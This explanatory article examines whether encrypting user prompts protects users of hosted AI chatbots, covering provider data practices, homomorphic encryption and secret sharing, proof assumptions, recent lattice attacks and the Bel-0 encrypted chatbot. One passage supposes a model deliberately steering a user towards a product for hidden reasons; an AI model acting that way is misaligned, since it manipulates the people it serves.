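# Is Encrypting User Inputs Enough to Protect the Users of Hosted AI Models?

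## What does an AI provider hold about its users, and what would encryption hide?

A hosted model is an AI model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that runs on a company's servers and that people reach over the internet. The company, called the provider, chooses the software, the rules of use and the weights, which are the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds. The client is the user's device, with the app or browser on it. Running a trained model on an input is called inference. With a hosted model, inference happens on the provider's machines, so the user's question has to travel there, and it normally arrives in a form the provider can read.

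Secure two-party inference is a cryptographic protocol that lets a user and a provider run a model jointly. The provider doesn't learn the user's question and the user doesn't learn the model's weights, beyond what the agreed output reveals. *On the Protection of Private Information in Machine Learning Systems* (Abadi, Erlingsson and colleagues, 2017) already pointed to cryptography as a way to protect what people send to a trained model, and treated the protection of training data as a separate problem. How much a user gains from this protocol depends on what the provider would otherwise hold.

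### One request, from device to server and back

Suppose a user pastes a blood test into a chatbot and asks what it means. The test shows an HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar) of 7.1 per cent, which is in the diabetic range.

An AI provider holds information about its users besides the questions they ask. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), which covers consumers but not business customers, lists the name, contact details, date of birth, payment information and transaction history of users with accounts. Each request also gives OpenAI an IP address (the number that identifies a connection on the internet), the date and time, the browser type and device identifiers. OpenAI estimates the user's general area from the IP address. None of this is medical, but from it the provider can tell that a particular person, on a particular phone in a particular town, asked something at two in the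 morning.

A prompt may include more than typed text. OpenAI also collects uploaded files, images, audio and data from services the user has connected. A PDF lab report probably includes the names of the clinic and the doctor too. While the model runs, the server's memory holds the whole prompt in readable form, along with the intermediate values of the calculation.

The server also produces the answer, so an ordinary provider has it before the user does. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* (2024), which the company has since replaced, listed both inputs and outputs among the data the company collected, and warned that personal data in a prompt may reappear in the reply. A reply such as "A value of 7.1 per cent suggests diabetes" reveals nearly everything that was sensitive in the question.

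Abadi and colleagues noted that a system may not need to store the inputs it receives for inference, but chatbot companies store them anyway, partly because users want their history. OpenAI keeps chats until the user deletes them, then removes them within 30 days. It makes exceptions for legal duties, security and abuse, and for material it has already de-identified and used to improve its models. Some providers offer certain customers zero data retention, a promise not to store prompts or answers after processing a request.

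The provider also holds the model's weights, any hidden instructions that accompany the user's message, and the filters around the model. The user sees none of these.

### Four groups of harm

The user with the blood test faces four kinds of risk: disclosure, deduction, harmful conduct by the model, and having no way to check or contest what happens.

Disclosure happens when readable content reaches someone the user did not choose. A thief may copy it in a breach, an employee may open it, a court may order the provider to produce it, or the provider may train its next model on it. Providers' terms allow some of these disclosures. OpenAI shares personal data with authorities where the law requires it, or where the company decides, in its sole discretion, that someone has broken its terms. The administrator of a business account can read that account's content. Training is the most common route.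 *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compared the policies of six US developers and found that all six appeared to train on users' chats by default, that some kept chats indefinitely, and that the training data could include health data. Abadi and colleagues explained that people may happily use the service but object to training because they benefit immediately from inference, while the benefit of training on the same data is much harder to see.

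A provider can also deduce things a user never stated, without any leak, either from the answers or from traces such as when and where requests come from. Privacy writers also call this "inference", a word the AI field already uses for running a model. OpenAI personalises advertisements for users of its Free and Go plans, subject to their settings, and may estimate a user's age. It also states that it does not process sensitive data to infer characteristics about people. Some users worry mainly about what can be deduced from their data and how it is used. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (Ganesh, More and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical user, Avery, who is preparing for a marathon and mainly fears targeted advertising if the chat history leaks or the company sells it.

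Harmful conduct covers what the model says or does to the user. The model might misread the blood test, reassure someone who ought to see a doctor, or steer them towards a product for reasons they would not accept if they knew them. This can happen without the provider reading anything, because the provider supplies the model. Some of this conduct is error, and OpenAI tells users not to rely on the factual accuracy of its models' output, but some could be deliberate.

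The last group concerns what the user can find out when any of the others occurs. The user cannot see which model answered, what hidden instructions it ran under, or whether the data was deleted after 30 days. In practice, the user has to rely on the privacy policy. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that such policies are highly vague and require a college reading level. King and colleagues had to consult at least six documents to establish OpenAI's practices.

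A provider can also change its policy after users have read and relied on it. In 2024 Anthropic ruled out training on consumer chats unless its systems had flagged them, the user had reported them, or the user had opted in. According to Anthropic's *Summary of changes to our Privacy Policy* (2025), from 28 September 2025 the company may train on consumer chats if the user allows it, and keeps those chats for five years. Anthropic presents this as the user's choice, while a Stanford news article (2025) described it as a default that users have to opt out of.

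### The gap that ordinary encryption leaves

Providers already encrypt user data. Encryption turns readable data (plaintext) into ciphertext, which looks like noise to anyone without the key. In its 2024 policy, Anthropic promised encryption "in transit and at rest", the usual pair. Encryption in transit protects the prompt between phone and server, so an eavesdropper on the network sees only ciphertext. Encryption at rest protects stored copies, so a thief can't read a stolen disk without the key.

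The provider normally holds the keys for encryption both in transit and at rest. The server decrypts each prompt before running the model, because ordinary software can only run a model on plaintext. These two measures therefore protect prompts from outsiders but do very little to protect them from the provider. A court can order the company to hand over the readable text, an employee with enough access can read it, and a training pipeline can use it.

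In *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) describe "service provider flows", in which an outside party computes on someone's data and returns the result. In nearly every such case, from a visit to the doctor to film recommendations, that party has had to see all the inputs. They argue that cryptography removes this need, and that "we need a copy of your data to serve you" becomes a weaker excuse as the tools mature.

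Secure two-party inference is the tool for hosted models, and it relies mainly on fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) and secret sharing. FHE allows any computation on ciphertexts without decrypting them. Secret sharing splits a number into random-looking parts that reveal it only when combined. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (2026) describes a recent system that runs Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta. The client keeps the secret key and sends an encrypted prompt. The server, which holds the weights in plaintext, computes on the ciphertext and returns an encrypted result that only the client can open. For the user with the blood test, this changes only some of what the provider holds.

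| Point in the request | What an ordinary provider holds | What it holds under secure two-party inference |
|---|---|---|
| Signing in | Name, contact details, payment record | The same |
| Sending the question | IP address, time, device, general location | The same |
| Running the model | Prompt and intermediate values in plaintext | Ciphertext or random-looking shares |
| Returning the answer | Answer in plaintext | In the standard design, nothing it can read |
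| Afterwards | Stored conversation and usage records | Usage records, but no readable conversation |
| Throughout | Weights, software and rules | The same |

The Llama 3 system's guarantee assumes a semi-honest server, which follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the data passing through. The guarantee does not cover a malicious server, which may deviate from the protocol, or side channels, which are clues such as timing that leak from the physical running of a computation. The system also does not try to protect the provider's weights, so it covers only one of the two secrets in the full definition of secure two-party inference.

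Companies can also narrow the gap with a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area of a processor meant to keep even the machine's operator from reading what runs inside. The hardware signs a statement, called an attestation, about which code is running there. The data still becomes plaintext inside the chip, so the user relies on the chip's design to protect it.

### What kind of protection this is

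A user might want more than privacy from this exchange. Trask and colleagues use the term "structured transparency" for arrangements that allow information to be used only for an agreed purpose, and they divide the problem into five parts.

- Input privacy: the party that computes does not learn the data it computes on.
- Output privacy: the party that receives a result cannot work back from it to the input.
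- Input verification: the recipient can check that the information going in came from a source they trust.
- Output verification: the recipient can check that the result came from the agreed computation.
- Flow governance: everyone with a stake in how the information is used has a guarantee that the flow will keep to that use, which includes control over who may alter it.

*Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) illustrates privacy, verification and flow governance with a letter. The letter is the data, and carrying it is the computation. The envelope provides input privacy because the postal service handles the letter without reading it. The writer provides output privacy by leaving out sensitive details. A signature provides input verification, and a wax seal provides output verification by showing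 that nobody tampered with the letter on the way. Flow governance is a safe whose combination only the recipient knows.

Secure inference protects input privacy very well, but the other four parts are mostly missing. One of these is output privacy. In the standard design, the provider receives no result, so it has nothing to work back from. If a designer lets the provider see the answer, the answer still reveals the diabetes, even though the input stays hidden. *How can PETs help with data protection compliance*, guidance on privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs) from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, makes the same distinction. It says that secure multiparty computation, the wider family that includes two-party protocols, provides input privacy, but warns that the output may still contain personal information.

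A semi-honest protocol assumes that the provider loaded the right model, so it gives the user no way to verify this. Bluemke and colleagues ask how anyone receiving a prediction can know that it came from the model that passed an audit, and their answer relies on separate cryptographic evidence.

It is harder to say whether encryption provides flow governance. Trask and colleagues count secure computation among the tools for it, because it limits reuse mathematically rather than through threats of legal action. This is true for the content of the prompt, since a provider that has only ciphertext cannot quietly turn the blood test into training data. But the provider still decides which model runs, under what rules, and whether to keep offering the encrypted service.

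The comparison with a letter also fails because a postal service has no say in the reply, whereas an AI provider's model writes it. Even if encryption hides a user's messages perfectly, the advice that comes back can be bad or slanted. Trask and colleagues concede something similar when they discuss misuse, noting that a malevolent actor could train an algorithm on people's online activity in a perfectly encrypted way and still use the results to manipulate them.

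The ICO's definition of input privacy is also stricter than the one the Llama 3 system meets, because it requires that the processing party be unable to derive the input even from side channels such as query timings. *Privacy considerations for LLMs and other AI models* (Nie, Dave and Lewis, 2025) applies the term mainly to the data that trains a model, so a company could truthfully claim input privacy in that sense and still read every prompt.

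### Secrecy and appropriate flow

Nissenbaum's influential theory, set out in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), starts from the norms of particular settings rather than from who can read what. It holds that information should move in ways that suit the context it came from. Bit by Bit's *Privacy*, a section of a textbook on social research, gives the example that most people would not mind their doctor passing their records to another doctor, but would mind very much if the doctor sold the same records to a marketing company. The information is identical in both cases, so its sensitivity cannot explain the difference. *Position* (Shvartzshnaider and Duddu, 2025) lists five things to specify before judging a flow of information: sender, subject, recipient, type of information, and the condition under which it moves. When a patient sends a doctor their own medical data for a check-up,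 all five suit the context. If the patient pastes the same data into a chatbot, the recipient becomes a software company and the condition becomes its terms of service.

Under contextual integrity, encryption stops a flow of information whether or not the flow is appropriate. Users often want it stopped, since few people intend to tell a software company about their blood sugar. But the theory also treats some sharing as appropriate, and Shvartzshnaider and Duddu give the example of a patient who shares sensitive health information with the emergency services. They complain that researchers often overlook this. Of nine works that applied contextual integrity to language models, they judged that only one treated privacy as appropriate flow, while the others fell back on notions such as leakage or data minimisation. Hosted chatbots already have flows that someone might defend as appropriate.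 For instance, OpenAI can alert a parent who has linked accounts with a teenager when it detects a serious safety concern, which it cannot do if it cannot read the messages.

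## How can a server run a model on data it cannot read?

Cryptographers have two ways to run a model on data the server cannot read, which *ENSI* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls non-interactive and interactive secure inference. Non-interactive systems, such as the Llama 3 system, rely on homomorphic encryption alone. In interactive systems, the client and the server hold secret shares of every number in the calculation and exchange messages at each layer of the model. The distinction is not sharp, because many interactive systems also use homomorphic encryption for part of the calculation.

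A neural network alternates between linear and non-linear steps. A linear step multiplies the inputs by weights and adds up the products. A non-linear step does something that multiplying and adding can't, such as replacing every negative number with zero. Linear steps are fairly easy to compute on hidden data, and most of the inventive work in this field is on the non-linear ones.

### Arithmetic on encrypted numbers

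Modern homomorphic encryption hides a number by adding a quantity that only the key holder can subtract, plus a small random error. In a toy version, suppose a client whose secret key is 17 encrypts the number 3. The client multiplies 3 by 100 to get 300, picks a random number, say 41, and multiplies that by the key to get 697. It then adds the 300 and an error of 2 to get 999. The ciphertext is the pair (41, 999). Encrypting 5 the same way, with a random number of 88 and an error of 1, gives (88, 1997).

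To decrypt a pair, the client multiplies the first number by the key, 17, subtracts the product from the second number, and divides by 100 to undo the scaling. For the first pair, 999 − 697 = 302, which gives 3.02 and rounds to 3. The server doesn't know the key, so it can't tell how much of 999 comes from the key and how much from the message.

The server can still calculate a weighted sum without reading the inputs or the result. Suppose its weights are 2 and 4, so the true result for the input (3, 5) is 2 × 3 + 4 × 5 = 26. The server multiplies both numbers of the first pair by 2, multiplies both numbers of the second pair by 4, and adds the pairs together to get (434, 9986). The client decrypts this to 9986 − 434 × 17 = 2608, or 26.08, which rounds to 26.

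Real keys contain thousands of numbers, and the arithmetic wraps around at a very large modulus, the way a clock does at twelve. Most recent systems for language models use a scheme called CKKS, which works with approximate decimals and packs many of them into one ciphertext. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) uses ciphertexts with room for 32,768 numbers and fills half of that space. A single operation acts on all the numbers in a ciphertext at once. Encryption also uses fresh randomness each time, so two encryptions of the same question look different.

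The server can also multiply two ciphertexts together, which the toy scheme leaves out. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, need this for attention, the step that compares each part of the text with the others. Both factors in that multiplication come from the user's data, so both are ciphertexts. To multiply them, the server needs evaluation keys, extra key material that the client sends with the prompt.

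### The same step on secret shares

In the example above, the client sees 26. That is a problem if 26 is only an intermediate value and the provider wants to keep its weights secret, because a client that sees such values can learn both weights by submitting (1, 0) and then (0, 1).

In an interactive protocol, the server therefore adds a random mask to the result before returning it. If the mask is 50, the server adds 50 (scaled up to 5000) under encryption and keeps −50, and the client decrypts 76. The 76 and the −50 are shares of the result because they add up to 26, which neither party has seen. In a real protocol, the server also mixes in a fresh encryption of zero and some extra error. Otherwise the client could work out the weights by comparing the 434 in the returned pair with its own 41 and 88.

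The mask hides the result only if the server draws it from the whole range of possible numbers. If the client knew that masks always lay between 1 and 100, it could infer from 76 that the result lay between −24 and 75. Making the arithmetic wrap around prevents this. If it wraps at 100, −50 is the same as 50, so the shares are 76 and 50, which add up to 126, or 26 after wrapping. Every result from 0 to 99 is then equally compatible with the client's 76. *AriaNN* (Ryffel, Tholoniat and colleagues, 2020) uses this construction with numbers that typically have 32 bits.

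Delphi, a system that Mishra and colleagues published in 2020, does the slow encrypted part before the client even has a question. *Towards Fast and Scalable Private Inference* (2023) sets out the procedure, which works as follows with the numbers used here:

1. In advance, the client picks random numbers, say (6, 1), and sends them encrypted. The server computes 2 × 6 + 4 × 1 − 50 = −34 under encryption, and the client decrypts and stores −34.
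2. Later, the client wants a result for (3, 5). It subtracts its random numbers and sends the difference, (−3, 4), without encryption.
3. The server computes 2 × (−3) + 4 × 4 + 50 = 60.

The shares are 60 and −34, which add up to 26. The server has received (−3, 4), which could have come from any input, since the server does not have the random numbers. Once the question arrives, the server does only ordinary arithmetic, which standard processor and graphics-card libraries can speed up, as *Sphynx* (2021) points out.

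### Why non-linear steps are hard

The simplest common non-linear function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For the true value, 26, ReLU gives 26. If the two parties apply it separately to their shares, the client gets 76 and the server gets 0, which add up to 76 instead of 26. Computing ReLU correctly requires the sum of the shares, which neither party may see.

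Delphi solves this with a garbled circuit, an idea from the computer scientist Andrew Yao. The server writes the function as a network of simple logic gates. For each wire, it generates two random labels, one for 0 and one for 1. For each gate, it makes a table containing the correct output label encrypted under each combination of input labels. A client that holds one label for each incoming wire can decrypt exactly one row of each table. It can work through the whole circuit this way without knowing what any of the labels stand for.

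The client still has to get the labels that match its own share. If it asked for them openly, the server would learn the share. If the server sent both labels for every wire, the client could run the circuit on any input. Oblivious transfer, another cryptographic protocol, solves both problems. The client gets one of two labels and learns nothing about the other, and the server does not learn which one the client got.

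Inside the garbled circuit, Delphi adds the two shares, applies ReLU and subtracts a new mask that the client has chosen. With shares of 76 and −50 and a new mask of 9, the output is 26 − 9 = 17. The server decodes the 17, the client keeps the 9, and the next layer starts from these shares. *CrypTFlow2* (2020) later found that the non-linear layers took up most of Delphi's running time. It replaced the garbled circuits with comparison protocols built on oblivious transfer, which made those layers 20 to 30 times faster.

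Ryffel and colleagues do the comparison differently. Suppose the hidden value is again 26, and a random mask of 50 has been split so that neither party knows it. Each party adds its share of the mask to its share of the value, and they reveal the total, 76. Asking whether 26 is at or below zero is now the same as asking whether 76 is at or below the secret mask. The parties hold keys that let each of them compute a share of the yes-or-no answer. This takes one exchange of messages, where some earlier systems needed about ten. But a trusted third party, or another protocol between the two, has to supply the keys in advance. The comparison also goes wrong in less than one case in a million, when the masked total wraps around.

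A server that uses only homomorphic encryption gets no help from the client during the computation, and CKKS allows only addition and multiplication. The server therefore has to replace every non-linear function with a polynomial, which is made up of sums and products. This is harder for transformers than for older networks, because transformers rely on functions that are harder to replace than ReLU. Softmax, which turns a list of scores into proportions that add up to one, needs exponentials and division. The normalisation steps, which keep numbers at a steady size, divide by a square root.

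A polynomial approximates such a function well only over a limited range. For example, 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 approximates the exponential function. At x = 1 it gives 2.67, close to the correct 2.72, but at x = 5 it gives 39 instead of 148. The server can't detect an out-of-range input because it can't read the input.

The team behind the encrypted Llama system described earlier first ran the model on ordinary text to see how large the numbers get, then added safety margins because these runs do not guarantee that every prompt stays in range. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* explains that, under a standard bound, the required degree (the highest power in the polynomial) can grow in proportion to the width of the range, and it rises further as the permitted error shrinks. A few extreme values therefore increase the computation needed for all the others. The team borrowed two remedies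 from earlier work. One puts a fixed piece of text before the prompt to absorb the extreme values that tend to occur at the start. The other rotates the model's internal coordinates so that large values spread over many of them.

He and colleagues replace softmax with an attention step built on the sigmoid, a simpler function that handles each score separately. They report that the model does not need retraining.

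**Bootstrapping.** In the toy calculation, the errors of 2 and 1 grew to 8. If the error grew large enough, the client would round to the wrong number. CKKS limits this growth by giving each ciphertext a limited number of levels, and each multiplication uses one. With Kanpak and Unat's settings, a refreshed ciphertext can go through 13 multiplications in a row, but one run of a transformer needs far more.

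Bootstrapping renews the budget. In effect, the server runs the decryption procedure inside the encryption, using an encrypted copy of the client's secret key, and obtains a fresh ciphertext of the same number. One bootstrap takes about a thousand times as much computation as a multiplication. Even after several optimisations, Kanpak and Unat's system needs 1,072 bootstraps to generate a single word or word fragment with GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that is tiny by current standards. A method by He and colleagues avoids some of this computation by building the refresh into the normalisation step.

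### Choosing the next word

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it scores every token in its vocabulary, which contains 50,257 tokens in GPT-2. It then picks the highest-scoring token or draws one at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be drawn. The server feeds the chosen token back into the model to produce the next one.

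The simplest way to do this under encryption is for the server to return the encrypted scores and let the client decrypt them, pick a token, encrypt it and send it back. The client then has to stay online for the whole answer. It also sees the score of every token, which reveals more about the provider's model than the words alone would.

If the server is to choose, it has to find the largest number in a list it can't read. Older methods run a knockout tournament. With GPT-2's vocabulary that takes 16 rounds, and each comparison needs a deep and expensive polynomial. Avitan, Baruch and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data*, propose a method called CutMax that makes no comparisons at all. It repeats two operations:

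1. Subtract the average from every score, divide by a multiple of the standard deviation (a measure of spread), and add 1. Scores above the average end up above 1, and scores below it end up below 1.
2. Raise every result to a fixed odd power. This enlarges numbers above 1 and shrinks numbers between 0 and 1.

For the scores 1, 2 and 6, the average is 3 and the standard deviation is about 2.16. The server subtracts the average from each score, divides by twice the standard deviation and adds 1, which gives roughly 0.54, 0.77 and 1.69. It raises these to the eleventh power, giving about 0.001, 0.055 and 330, and then divides each by their total. The result is very nearly (0, 0, 1), which shows that the third token has the highest score. A list of tens of thousands of scores takes three or four rounds.

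Without decrypting this list of zeros and a one, the server multiplies it by the model's embedding table, which holds a row of numbers for each token. The zeros cancel every row except the chosen token's, leaving an encryption of that row for the server to use in the next step. Since the server handles all the rows in the same way, its work doesn't reveal which token was chosen. Kanpak and Unat built the first system to run this entire loop on a graphics-card server, so the client sends one encrypted prompt and collects an encrypted answer at the end. The server can't see when the answer is complete, so the system fixes the number of tokens beforehand. The approximations also made the encrypted system pick a different token at some steps than the ordinary model would have.

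Models usually choose tokens with some randomness. Avitan and colleagues have the server add random noise from the Gumbel distribution to the encrypted scores before it looks for the largest. Each token then has exactly the same chance of being chosen as it would under softmax.

### From CryptoNets to Llama

Craig Gentry built the first fully homomorphic scheme in 2009. CryptoNets (2016) ran a neural network on encrypted data, using squares as the non-linear functions because they need only multiplication. Gazelle (2018) combined homomorphic encryption for linear layers with garbled circuits for non-linear ones, and Delphi (2020) moved most of the encryption to a preparatory phase. CrypTFlow2 (2020) and Cheetah (2022) then made two-party protocols much faster. Interactive systems for transformers followed, including Iron, BOLT, BumbleBee and PUMA, which ran a Llama model with seven billion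 parameters. NEXUS and THOR ran transformers using only homomorphic encryption, and the 2026 systems described here take the same approach.

### What exactly the proof promises

Cryptographers define the privacy of such a protocol by asking whether someone could have forged everything the server sees. Let M be the provider's model, x the user's prompt and f(M, x) the answer that M gives to x. The server's view consists of its own model, its own random choices and every message that reaches it. Sim, short for simulator, is an efficient algorithm that tries to produce a fake view without knowing x. If only the client receives the answer, the guarantee is that for every M and x,

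View(M, x) ≈ Sim(M)

The sign ≈ means that no algorithm could tell the real view from the fake one in feasible time, except with negligible probability. If the server could work out from the real messages that the user has diabetes, it could do the same with the fake ones, since it can't tell the two apart. But the simulator made the fake ones without the prompt, so they can't contain anything about diabetes. The server therefore learns nothing about x from the protocol.

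For homomorphic encryption, the simulator encrypts zeros. Kanpak and Unat argue that the server's view is indistinguishable from the same public settings and keys together with encryptions of zero. The server computes all later ciphertexts itself from what it received. In the Delphi example, the server received (−3, 4), and a simulator could draw two random numbers instead.

The simulator also receives a few facts that the protocol treats as public. In Kanpak and Unat's system, these include the length of the prompt and the number of tokens to generate, so the guarantee does not hide them. A matching definition protects the provider's weights by requiring that someone be able to simulate the client's view from x and f(M, x) alone, so the client learns nothing about the weights beyond what the answer shows.

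If the server also receives the answer, the guarantee becomes

View(M, x) ≈ Sim(M, f(M, x))

The simulator now gets the answer as an input. The protocol still reveals nothing beyond the answer, but the definition doesn't limit what the answer itself reveals. A reply that discloses the user's diabetes therefore doesn't violate the definition. In the extreme case, M repeats the prompt, so f(M, x) = x and the simulator gets the whole prompt as its input. The protocol is still perfectly secure by this definition, even though it hides none of the prompt.

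CKKS carries another risk if the client sends decrypted results back to the server. Each decrypted number still contains a small error from the encryption, and a server that sees enough of these numbers exactly can work out the secret key. Kanpak and Unat rule out this attack because their client never returns a decrypted result. A design that does return raw results needs added protection, usually extra random noise to hide the error.

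### What the proof assumes

The Llama system's assumption of a semi-honest server is the usual one. Kanpak and Unat state it outright, as do He and colleagues, who call it "honest-but-curious". Ryffel and colleagues also justify it, with the example of a hospital and an AI company that care about their reputations and would face a backlash if caught cheating. But this deterrent works only if someone notices the cheating, and they concede that a model owner could load a different model that makes poor or biased predictions, and that the data owner would find this hard to detect.

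How much the assumption matters for privacy depends on the design. With homomorphic encryption alone, a server that breaks the rules still has only ciphertexts. It can ruin the answer but can't read the prompt, as long as the client never reacts in a way the server can observe. If the client resends its question whenever the answer decrypts to nonsense, the server could learn something by returning deliberately damaged ciphertexts and watching for retries. Interactive protocols are more exposed. In the garbled-circuit example, a cheating server could build a circuit that leaves out the final subtraction. The client can't read the circuit, so it would run it as usual, and the server would decode 26 instead of 17. Stronger protocols can catch this kind of cheating, but they add overhead.

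The protection also assumes correct software, because the proof covers only the protocol. An app that picks predictable random numbers or mistakenly sends the secret key to the provider would destroy the protection. Kanpak and Unat leave timing and memory side channels out of their analysis because, they argue, the order of operations and the memory addresses depend only on public values. That is a good argument as long as the code behaves that way.

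The security of these schemes rests on the assumption that certain mathematical problems are hard. In the toy scheme, anyone who knew that (41, 999) was an encryption of 3 could find the key by dividing 699 by 41, which gives 17.05, and rounding to 17. With a real key, each ciphertext gives one equation with thousands of unknowns, and the usual ways of solving such equations fail because of the small errors. Cryptographers call this problem learning with errors, or LWE. They class it as a lattice problem because finding the key amounts to finding the nearest point in a grid with a huge number of dimensions. CKKS uses a variant called Ring-LWE, whose equations have a regular pattern that makes calculation much faster but that an attacker might be able to exploit. Bootstrapping also relies on circular security, the assumption that a client can safely publish its secret key encrypted under that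 same key.

### Have the attacks of 2026 changed the parameters?

Designers choose the size of the ring, the modulus and the errors so that the best known attack would need about 2¹²⁸ operations, which they call 128-bit security. For homomorphic encryption, they can consult the *Security Guidelines* of the standards group HomomorphicEncryption.org, which also recommends the lattice estimator, a tool that calculates how much computation known attacks would need.

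An attack that runs on ordinary computers has pushed some published FHE parameters below the 128-bit security target. *Careful with the Ring* (Hou and Jiang, 2026) describes the attack on Ring-LWE with sparse keys, in which most entries are zero. FHE designers like sparse keys because they reduce the computation needed for bootstrapping. The attack uses the ring's regular pattern to cut the estimated work by up to 13 bits, a factor of about 8,000, and 12 of the 16 recent parameter sets the paper examined dropped below 128 bits. The attack still doesn't let anyone read users' prompts, since breaking a set that began at 128 bits would take around 2¹¹⁵ operations. But designers who want the full margin back will have to use denser keys, a smaller modulus or a larger ring, all of which make the system slower or less capable.

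AI systems are also being used to find weaknesses. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. On 30 November, Anthropic announced a more fundamental result, a quantum algorithm for some versions of Ring-LWE and its close relative Module-LWE. Its running time is quasi-polynomial in the size of the ring, so it grows much more slowly than cryptographers had expected.

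Module-LWE underlies ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two encryption and signature standards from the US standards agency NIST. The new attack would need far more computation to break these standards than older attacks that are already infeasible, according to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions. The assessment was written by cryptographers, several of whom Anthropic had briefed two weeks earlier. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises organisations that use the standards to do nothing for now, because a hasty switch is more likely to expose data than the attack is.

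The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was blunter. Before the paper came out, he concluded in *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) that the ring-based problems can no longer count as hard for quantum computers, although he saw no imminent danger. After reading the paper, he added a qualification, which Tsai (2026) quotes in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*. The computation the attack requires also grows exponentially with the lattice's rank, roughly the number of ring-sized blocks in it, so much depends on whether anyone can slow that growth.

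This is less reassuring for homomorphic encryption than for the NIST standards. ML-KEM keeps its ring at degree 256 and gains security by raising the rank. FHE instead uses a very low rank and an enormous ring, with a degree of 65,536 in Kanpak and Unat's system. The new attack gains most when the rank is low and the ring is large. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the attack took n raised to the power log₂ n operations, where n is the degree. Doubling n from 65,536 would then multiply the work by 2³³. Under the older expectation of exponential growth, doubling n would square the work, which for a 128-bit system means multiplying it by 2¹²⁸. Enlarging the ring is the usual way to make FHE safer, but it would add far less security against this attack. CIRG's estimates of the work required cover the NIST standards and not FHE, so they don't show how secure encrypted inference is.

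Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers on mainstream lattice schemes, and no better quantum attack on lattices without the ring structure. A separate note, *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), which ChatGPT wrote under the prompting of the cryptographer Nigel Smart, derives a somewhat faster attack for ordinary computers on Ring-LWE with binary keys. The attack would be an improvement only at astronomical sizes, and the note disclaims any practical attack.

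The AI-found attacks have therefore changed no official parameters so far. NIST had made no statement by 1 December, and CIRG recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography and choosing the highest security level each application can support. It also encourages hybrids, which combine schemes based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both. A messaging app can use a hybrid quite easily, but there is no obvious way to do so for encrypted inference, because the server has to compute on the ciphertext and nearly all practical FHE is based on lattices. Dropping the ring structure would also require much more computation, because FHE schemes rely on it to pack thousands of numbers into one ciphertext.

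A provider can store the ciphertexts and evaluation keys it receives for as long as it likes. If someone finds a practical attack on Ring-LWE in twenty years, the provider will be able to decrypt the prompts it stored today, including the one with the user's blood test.

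## How much can encrypted models do today, and what do companies use instead?

On 30 November 2026 Belfort, a company that grew out of a cryptography lab at KU Leuven, released Bel-0, a chatbot that never decrypts what its users type. Bel-0 runs Llama 3.1 8B, an open Meta model with about eight billion weights, under FHE. It uses eight Nvidia B200s, which are graphics chips (GPUs) for AI data centres. Belfort's *Current limitations* gives its speed as 1.7 tokens per second. The first token arrives after 4.8 seconds, so a 100-token answer takes about a minute. Faisal (2026) reported in *Bel-0 Runs an AI Chatbot on Data It Never Decrypts* that the same model is roughly 70 times faster without encryption.

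Encryption barely reduces the model's accuracy. In a test of 304,061 tokens, Bel-0 chose a different token from the ordinary model 0.028 per cent of the time, or about once in 3,600 tokens.

The user with the blood test could ask Bel-0 what an HbA1c of 7.1 per cent means, but probably couldn't paste in the whole lab report, because a prompt can have at most 128 tokens, or about 95 English words. The prompt and answer together can have at most 513 tokens. The user couldn't ask a follow-up question either, because Bel-0 keeps no history. Both limits come from the KV cache, where a language model saves intermediate results for all the text so far so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. Bel-0's cache consists of ciphertexts that have to stay in GPU memory, and it grows with every token. A longer conversation would require spreading the cache over more ciphertexts and adapting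 the attention step to work across them.

Bel-0 handles one request at a time. All users of the demonstration share one secret key, so Belfort tells them to enter only test data. A question and a 100-token answer take only about 1.4 megabytes of network traffic. But a user with their own secret key would first have to upload about 45 gigabytes of evaluation keys, which takes five hours at 20 megabits per second.

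### Earlier encrypted runs of Llama

Academic teams had run Llama under FHE before Bel-0, which Belfort calls the first large language model to run entirely on encrypted data. Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Cerium*, used eight B200s, as Belfort does, and took 43 seconds to process a prompt with Llama 3 8B and produce the first token, compared with 0.02 seconds without encryption. They also claimed to be first, but only for prefill, the stage in which the model reads the prompt. *TurboFHE* (2026) describes software that automatically works out how to divide such a job among several GPUs, and it ran the same implementation up to 1.24 times as fast.

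*Cachemir* (2026) tackled the next stage, in which the model writes its answer, and cut the time to 1.61 minutes per token. Making the KV cache work on ciphertexts sped up the calculation at least 28 times, and moving the work to a GPU made most basic encrypted operations 100 to 1,000 times faster. Themis, the Llama system from the earlier sections, followed in September 2026. It took 366 seconds to pass a 128-token prompt through all 32 layers on a single H100, an older Nvidia chip, and its makers claim only that it is the first open-source encrypted implementation of Llama 3 on GPUs. The fastest academic prototype, Sylph, reached 0.083 tokens per second, about a twentieth of Bel-0's speed.

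Others ran Llama under FHE before Belfort, but Belfort seems to have been the first to exceed one token per second and the first to offer a complete encrypted chatbot that the public can try.

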